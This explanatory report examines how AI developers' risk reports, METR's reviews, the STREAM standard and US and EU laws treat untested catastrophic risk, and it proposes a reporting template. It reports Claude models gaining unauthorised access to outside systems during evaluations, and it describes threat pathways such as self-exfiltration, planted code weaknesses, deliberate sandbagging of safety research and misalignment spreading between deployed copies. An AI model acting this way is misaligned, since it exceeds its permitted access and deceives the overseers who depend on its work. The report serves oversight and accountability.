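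The choice of "low" is still informative, because a company that publishes a higher rating than it thinks its arguments require is in effect allowing for uncovered risk. But readers cannot tell how large that allowance is or which gaps it is meant to cover.

### An incident that the February report missed

Recent incidents show how incomplete the evidence behind developers' reports can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

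Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

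The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk without knowing that the incident had happened. Knowing might not have changed the rating, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may not intend to harm anyone. But Anthropic cited incidents of this kind as its reason for raising the rating six months later.

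Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's seventh claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient. The report examines eight specific pathways, such as a model inserting hidden weaknesses into code or copying itself out of the company. In his view, good arguments against eight known pathways are weak evidence about the risk from an unexpected one, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. The eight would provide better evidence if the designers had not seen them before building the defences, as with a held-out test set. He also thinks the pathways miss events such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where much of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

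Mowshowitz is probably right that the list cannot support a claim of completeness. The overall rating may still be correct, and he agrees with "low". He considers the report a moderately good sign overall because it discloses many problems that Anthropic could have kept quiet.

The August report also omits cybercrime from its core threat models, which cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the omission odd. A reader who took the report's ratings as a summary of all the serious risks from Anthropic's models would miss the area where tests have most clearly found dangerous capabilities.

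### Full marks and moving thresholds

Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research had saturated by August, so the company had to rely more on evidence from its own staff. The Next Web reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebases, and that the company believed this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

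The evidence was thinnest for the most capable model. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. It was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, he gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. The researcher test is closer to the threat model, and an assessor who looked only at the general index would have missed this 12.5-point jump from Mythos 5 to Model 2. The researcher test also put Mythos 5 below its predecessor, so either the newer model was worse at this work or the test is imprecise.

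Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between the reports. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give those attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, saying this would have come close to admitting that the models had crossed the threshold.

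The new definition may be justified, since it describes a more specific and more testable ability. But a team of experts might gain a lot from a model that speeds up their work without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz similarly objects that substitution is a reasonable main scenario but not the only one. He would also set a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is close to triggering it. Because the definition changed, "not crossed" in August is not necessarily the same finding as "not crossed" in February.

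### What a system card inherits

Risk reports appear only every few months, so Anthropic relies on system cards for the models it releases in between. Several of these cards depend on comparisons with a model Anthropic has already assessed. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), published in May, concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), published in July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

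This is the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, so any gaps in the earlier testing carry over to the newer model's rating. The earlier rating can also go out of date quickly. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card relied on a "very low" rating for Fable 5, Anthropic raised its company-wide misalignment rating to "low".

In the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low but said it was higher than for previous Sonnet models. Comparisons with earlier models still help because the rating alone would not have shown this increase.

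Yes-or-no thresholds are still in use. On 1 September Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* for both (2026) describes Fable as having additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the two forms have the same underlying capability but different residual risk. Anthropic assesses the model against two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons and expert-level work. Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

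The second half of that finding is a rule-out claim, so its value depends on the tests. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed it and noted that the newest automated CB-2 evaluation that it knew of was from May, when Anthropic introduced a task on designing RNA sequences. MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic work with third parties on new CB-2 evaluations, run more evaluations with people, and arrange independent risk assessments.

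The recommendation about people is especially important for CB-2. The assessment is meant to determine whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. Measuring acceleration requires a controlled trial, and experts are harder to recruit than the novices in most uplift trials.

### Other developers' reports

OpenAI's precautionary classification of GPT-5 shows which safeguards apply, but it does not include an estimate of how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability. According to a summary of the later GPT-5.5 system card by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5 results as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro, and ran separate tests only where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect risk. The quality of this approach depends on that judgement. If the Pro setting lets the model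 put more work into each problem, testing it could reveal abilities that tests at the standard setting missed, as larger budgets did on the simulated company network.

Meta acknowledged gaps in its biology tests of the Code World Model and has since done more to combine its evidence. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares how several companies treat the risk of losing control of AI. Redwood rates Meta's report on its Muse Spark model well above xAI's Grok 4.1 model card and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, because Meta combines its evidence into an overall assessment. Redwood also says OpenAI reported substantially more evidence than xAI did.

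Redwood's main concern is that misalignment could spread from one running copy of a model to others while people are using them. Most of these documents omit this threat, and even Meta's assessment does not mention it. Tests before release usually examine a model in isolation, so they could miss misalignment that develops and spreads later.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview discusses this kind of spread, and Redwood largely agrees with the analysis. But none of the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, refer back to this analysis. Adding a threat model to a report improves coverage only if the threat model can change the final estimate. Readers can check for this by asking which sentence in the overall assessment would have to change if the estimate for one threat were ten times higher.

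Anthropic narrowed some of the claims in that document three days after publishing it. One corrected passage now says that it covers alignment failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. Another correction says that people had tried to defeat only one key component of a safeguard, not the whole system. Neither correction changed any test result, but the original wording, though only slightly different, could make untested risk look tested.

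External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found that it supports a claim about the company's own tests better than one about real use. Anthropic's February report has a similar weakness. Its evidence about written tasks was strong but became much less certain when Anthropic applied it to a real attacker.

### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, but its access has varied a great deal.

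| Review published | Subject | Evidence available to METR |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and answers to questions |
| March 2026 | Two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Automated research in the February risk report | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
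| October 2026 | Misalignment in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research in the August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |

METR agreed with Anthropic's pilot report that the risk was very low but disputed some details. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account by one of the report's authors at Anthropic, says that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic and could request information directly from many parts of the company. A separate team inside Anthropic also checked the report and reached the same conclusion, though it disagreed with some of the framing.

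METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in two rounds, first the version of 11 February and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in the revised version, but that more analysis would improve the report in some places. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version along the same lines. METR could not have considered the January incident in either round, because Anthropic did not find it until August.

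METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which it found inadequately supported. That finding concerns the argument, and the risk itself may still have been very low. Anthropic planned changes to the public text, and METR took them into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also tries to mark where the review's conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so readers can see which parts they could check themselves.

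The October review of the misalignment section drew on much less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but the right of veto makes a general absence of critical reviews harder to interpret, because readers might not learn about one that a company had blocked.

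A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find weak arguments and missing threat models, but is unlikely to find an incident that the developer overlooked. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing raw transcripts for METR, before any outsider had analysed them. Sharing the underlying evidence can therefore improve coverage even when the reviewer finds nothing new, because the developer has to work out what evidence it has.

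METR had better access for its November review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

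These two conclusions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should come before the point of serious danger. But a reader told only that METR agreed with the overall rating of "low" would miss the disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold. The evidence on that point is inconclusive, because METR's later estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company's research had even doubled in speed.

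The review also came out almost four months after the date it assessed. At the pace of progress METR estimates, time horizons would have roughly doubled in that time. The review's conclusion about the July models was still useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but it was already a poor guide to the risk from the newest models.

None of the five METR reviews covers chemical or biological weapons, the area in which Anthropic later had to correct its February estimate. The company's oversight trust can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so when the August report appeared. Anthropic did ask a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the misalignment section. The review, which took 24 minutes to produce, criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative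 incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Finding and publishing such problems is useful, but a review of Anthropic's models by one of Anthropic's models is not an independent check, particularly when the question is whether those models can be trusted.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks better auditing of the existing claims would not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. METR would have a large role in such investigations, but the history of the February report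 supports her argument, because its two most serious omissions were facts about Anthropic's systems that no reader could have found by checking the report's reasoning.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's own pilot study of rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. It covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Because the study assesses companies rather than individual models, it can include systems that have no system card.

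URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, lists "indirect undermining of human control" as outside the study's scope. That would probably exclude some of the pathways in Anthropic's reports, such as a model that keeps to its assigned work but deliberately does safety research badly, which could cause harm without a rogue deployment. An assessor who used METR's findings to estimate the total risk from misaligned agents would therefore have to estimate the risk from indirect routes separately, and could not use the pilot's evidence to argue that this risk is small.

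## Writing the statement of remaining risk

An assessor who has estimated the uncovered risk has to report it in a form that others can check. The most detailed published guide is STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drafted it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They wrote its 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect much of the reasoning to apply to cyber tests and tests of AI self-improvement.

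### What STREAM requires

For each test, the report has to name the capability the test measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the kind of weapon and the AI abilities that would help. For full credit, the report also has to give a reason to think the test is a suitable measure and note any major limits to its relevance.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a sample passage about a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. The passage justifies a troubleshooting test by citing consultants who often call troubleshooting a necessary step. It also includes the limitation that the questions don't involve pathogens that anyone has used as a weapon. These details let a reader who doubts the test see which claim to dispute.

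The report must also state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model lacks, or has, the capability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, explain why, and state whether the evaluators chose them before running the test. In another sample passage, undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the test is probably much easier than the real work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill.

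Other criteria help readers judge how much to trust a conclusion and for how long. Developers have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. They have to predict how performance will improve over the next three to six months as people find better tools, and over the next 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. They also have to report any notable disagreements and how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release.

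STREAM grades each test separately. It requires developers to report the limits of every test but not to list the steps that have no test, which is a large gap. A developer could document a single virology exam perfectly and earn full marks without mentioning how an attacker would obtain materials. McCaslin and colleagues intend the standard to grade reporting only, and warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. The simplest way to fill the gap is to print a coverage table beside the STREAM entries.

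The standard doesn't fully cover uplift trials either. An appendix gives preliminary advice from practitioners, many of whom found written attack plans a highly dubious proxy for real threats. This is a reason for caution about trials that test planning, such as Reflection's and Amazon's.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time.

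The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice of all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. None of the three gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. Readers need the elicitation details to judge how much a low score means, and the conditions to tell whether any result would have changed the company's decision.

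Some omissions changed how capable a model looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had faced a harder format of the virology test, so that comparison makes Gemini look better than it should. OpenAI used an easier format of the same virology test, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the format in the original report had hidden real progress.

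These scores involve judgement, and the reports they describe are now well over a year old. Reed and colleagues recommended scoring newer reports too, but nobody appears to have published a later STREAM scoring. Broader evidence suggests that poor documentation persists. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results, 78% of the results leave at least one item of the test's set-up undisclosed. Most of these come from general benchmarks, so the figure is only weak evidence about safety tests in particular.

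### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing the act's code of practice, which requires a risk framework that meets set criteria. The developer submits this framework to the EU AI Office. Submitting a framework is different from reporting how much of each threat model the tests covered.

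In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built on the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how equivalent federal rules could replace it.

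| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Have an independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
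| Report a measure of coverage | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The California reporting deadline comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the Illinois framework date comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The Act sets no separate start date for the summaries, so their date is uncertain.

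Under the New York act (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summary doesn't have to list the steps or actors that the tests left out, so an accurate summary of a narrow set of tests would comply. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

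New York and Illinois also limit catastrophic risk to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Millions of small phishing crimes would fall outside that definition, even if together they cost far more. Both laws also exclude risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because its rivals' models provide the same information.

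According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit sets Illinois apart. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

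The auditor checks compliance with the act, including whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework calls for two tests, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran both, even if those tests miss much of the threat model. The audit would still catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it.

New York could require a coverage table without passing a new law, because the office that administers the act can add reporting requirements by regulation. The table would be a modest addition.

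### Words, bands and ranges

Most developers state risk in words. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' policies below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, partly because the policies attached no measurable conditions to terms such as "severe" and "acceptable".

British intelligence analysts reduce this problem with a probability yardstick, which ties each verbal term to a numerical band. "Likely or probable", for example, means roughly 55% to 75%. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the yardstick to assess whether smaller wars make catastrophes more likely. They warn that their ratings express confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, so a "highly likely" increase could be tiny. They also call one pathway "somewhat likely", which is not a term on the yardstick, so even careful authors can fail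 to keep to it.

The yardstick is a poor fit for catastrophes because its lowest band, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. Righetti's median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic are 1.05% for one assisted by AI and 0.15% for one without AI, and both would get that label. Bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, would be more useful because they would separate these two estimates. But they would also separate Righetti's 1.05% from his reviewers' similar estimate of 0.6%, so a band shouldn't replace the estimate behind it.

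A numerical range shows the uncertainty directly. Righetti's 90% interval with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, which overlaps three of the proposed bands. Assessors can also add numerical estimates. Five separate threats that each have a 0.3% annual chance might all count as "very low", but the chance that at least one occurs in a year is nearly 1.5%.

The main objection to giving numbers is false precision. Kempkey and colleagues gave no numbers for loss of control because they thought the evidence too speculative. Their choice was reasonable, but a developer in the same position should print "no estimate" in the total, so that readers don't treat the missing figure as zero.

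Readers also should not mistake the error bars on a test score for the range of the risk. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%. That interval would be just as narrow if the questions had nothing to do with the real danger.

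The best compromise is to give the range first and then a verbal label with a published definition. The author should also say how good the evidence is, because an estimate of 1% from years of incident data deserves more trust than the same estimate from three specialists.

### Before safeguards and after them

Suppose one model would add $100 million of harm a year without its safeguards, which prevent 95% of it. Another has no safeguards and would add $5 million. Both have a residual risk of $5 million a year. If the first model's safeguards stop running, as Anthropic's filters did for contractors, its risk rises twentyfold, while the second model's stays the same. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the residual figure.

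Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue for reporting both results. They tested four models, now old, on harmless-looking chemistry questions and then on dangerous requests based on them.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
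| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column alone doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the second doesn't distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so the first column is only a proxy for what those versions could do.

STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active in each test and how hard the testers tried to get around them. Developers should also disclose any refusals that affected the results, since counting refusals as wrong answers makes a model with strong safeguards look less capable than it is. But removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the retraining that removed them also damaged the model. The higher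 of the two scores is the safer estimate of capability.

### A template, and one statement rewritten

The template below adds a list of untested steps, a numerical range and an expiry date to what STREAM requires. A developer would complete one for each threat model.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The actor, target, route, help from the model and size of the harm |
| Steps tested and untested | Each step marked as direct, proxy or untested, with the result |
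| Direction of likely error | Whether each mismatch makes the risk look larger or smaller |
| Estimate with range | Probability or expected harm, before and after safeguards |
| Main assumption | The untested belief that matters most, and the estimate if it is wrong |
| Safeguards relied on | What each has to prevent, who tested it, and which users it doesn't cover |
| Expiry date | A date, and any events that would end the statement sooner |
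| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Results that someone could observe, and what the developer would then do |

Here is an invented statement of a familiar kind: "After extensive testing, we found no evidence that our model materially assists ransomware attacks. We consider the risk low." Suppose the statement refers to the invented ransomware attack in the coverage table, the model gave no help in any test, and the company releases the model on 1 March 2027. The rewritten statement might look like this.

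| Field | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Criminal gangs use the model to attack companies. They make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $500,000. |
| Steps tested and untested | Tested by proxy, with no help found: exploiting an exposed application, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network, and stealing and encrypting files. Untested: deceiving an employee and extracting a ransom. |
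| Direction of likely error | Probably too low. The model worked without a skilled human guide, who might have got more out of it. |
| Estimate with range | Before safeguards, $8 million of added harm a year (range $0 to $34 million). After safeguards, $4 million, with the same range because the safeguards might fail. |
| Main assumption | Gangs make no more attempts than before. If they made twice as many, the added harm before safeguards would be about $70 million. |
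| Safeguards relied on | Filters and account monitoring, which the company expects to prevent half of the added harm. Outside testers have attacked the filters, but nobody has tested the monitoring. Customers who run their own filters are exempt. |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the company releases a stronger version or new tools for the model. |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | A trial in which the model raises gangs' success at deceiving employees to 60%, or reports of 1,500 attempts a year. Either would put the added harm before safeguards above $30 million, and the company would restrict access. |

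The $8 million figure is based on a guess that the model raises the gangs' success rate at deceiving employees from 20% to 30%, and the $34 million figure on a guess that the rate rises to 60%. Specialists may disagree with both figures, but there was nothing specific in the original statement for them to dispute.

In the rewritten version, the range extends past $30 million, the level at which the company has promised to restrict access. The uncertainty in that range comes entirely from phishing, which nobody tested, so a phishing trial would be more useful than another hacking benchmark. The $70 million figure lies outside the range because the range reflects only the uncertainty about phishing. Printing that figure separately keeps readers from thinking that the range covers everything.

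The statement expires after three months, which is a judgement based on how quickly models and tools improve. The risk may not have changed by then, but the company has to check the estimate before citing it again.

### What a developer can withhold

The template can be completed without details that would help attackers. An account of exactly how a model assisted with a weapon could serve as instructions, and a list of successful ways around the safeguards certainly would. A statement about biological risk can mark laboratory work as untested without naming an organism or a technique. If tests show that the model is unusually helpful at one stage, the public version can keep that stage's row and its mark while the confidential version explains the finding.

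Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends disclosing different levels of detail to different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets full details of any weakness it has to fix. When evaluators can't publish a set of questions, they can still describe how they made and checked it. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for omitting sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body.

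Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold their elicitation methods because the methods are commercially valuable or could help attackers. New York and Illinois let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

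Illinois's auditors can read the originals, though a developer may require them to read on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditors are checking compliance, so they may have no reason to ask whether a redacted passage undermines the risk estimate. A reviewer of the estimate needs the right to say whether the redacted material affects the conclusion, as METR had in its November review of Anthropic.

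Disclosure also makes gaming easier, because published test questions can leak into the training data of later models. The Canadian guidance therefore favours having an impartial outside body keep a large proportion of the questions private. It also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. A company could fill in every field of a template while choosing only tests that its model was sure to pass.

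Registering the tests and pass marks with an outside body beforehand prevents a company from changing them after it sees the results, but not from choosing easy tests. To address that, a reviewer with access to the model could pick an untested row and test it before release.
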